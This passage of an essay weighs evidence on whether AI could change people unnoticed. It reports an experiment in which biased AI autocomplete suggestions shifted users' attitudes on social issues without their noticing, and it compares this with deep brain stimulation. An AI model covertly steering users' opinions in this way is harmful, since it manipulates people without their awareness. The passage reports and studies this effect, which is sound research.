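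A second set of experiments comes closer to the merger Urban imagined, in which an AI's thoughts feel like one's own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write about social questions. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. Getting suggestions while writing also changed attitudes more than reading similar ones as ordinary text.

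These experiments are better evidence than DBS findings on whether an AI could influence people without their noticing. They involve an AI, healthy users and a proper comparison group. They also show that an AI can influence people unnoticed without any access to the brain, which weakens the idea that avoiding electrodes would keep us safe.

Studies of chatbots changing people's opinions are worse evidence about deeper changes. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is very different from making them stop caring about a parent, and the opinion may change back after the conversation ends. People can also argue with a chatbot or close the window. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is still better evidence about what happens when a device acts directly on a person's mood, desire or caution, without giving them anything to argue with.

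Altman writes that he can still remember having an attention span, and that his friends' young children don't know they should miss it. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that people who grow up with a technology may not know what they have lost to it. DBS patients mostly avoid this problem, because nearly all of them lived for decades without a device and their families remember what they were like. If a child grew up merged with an AI, neither the child nor the parents could compare the child with an earlier self.
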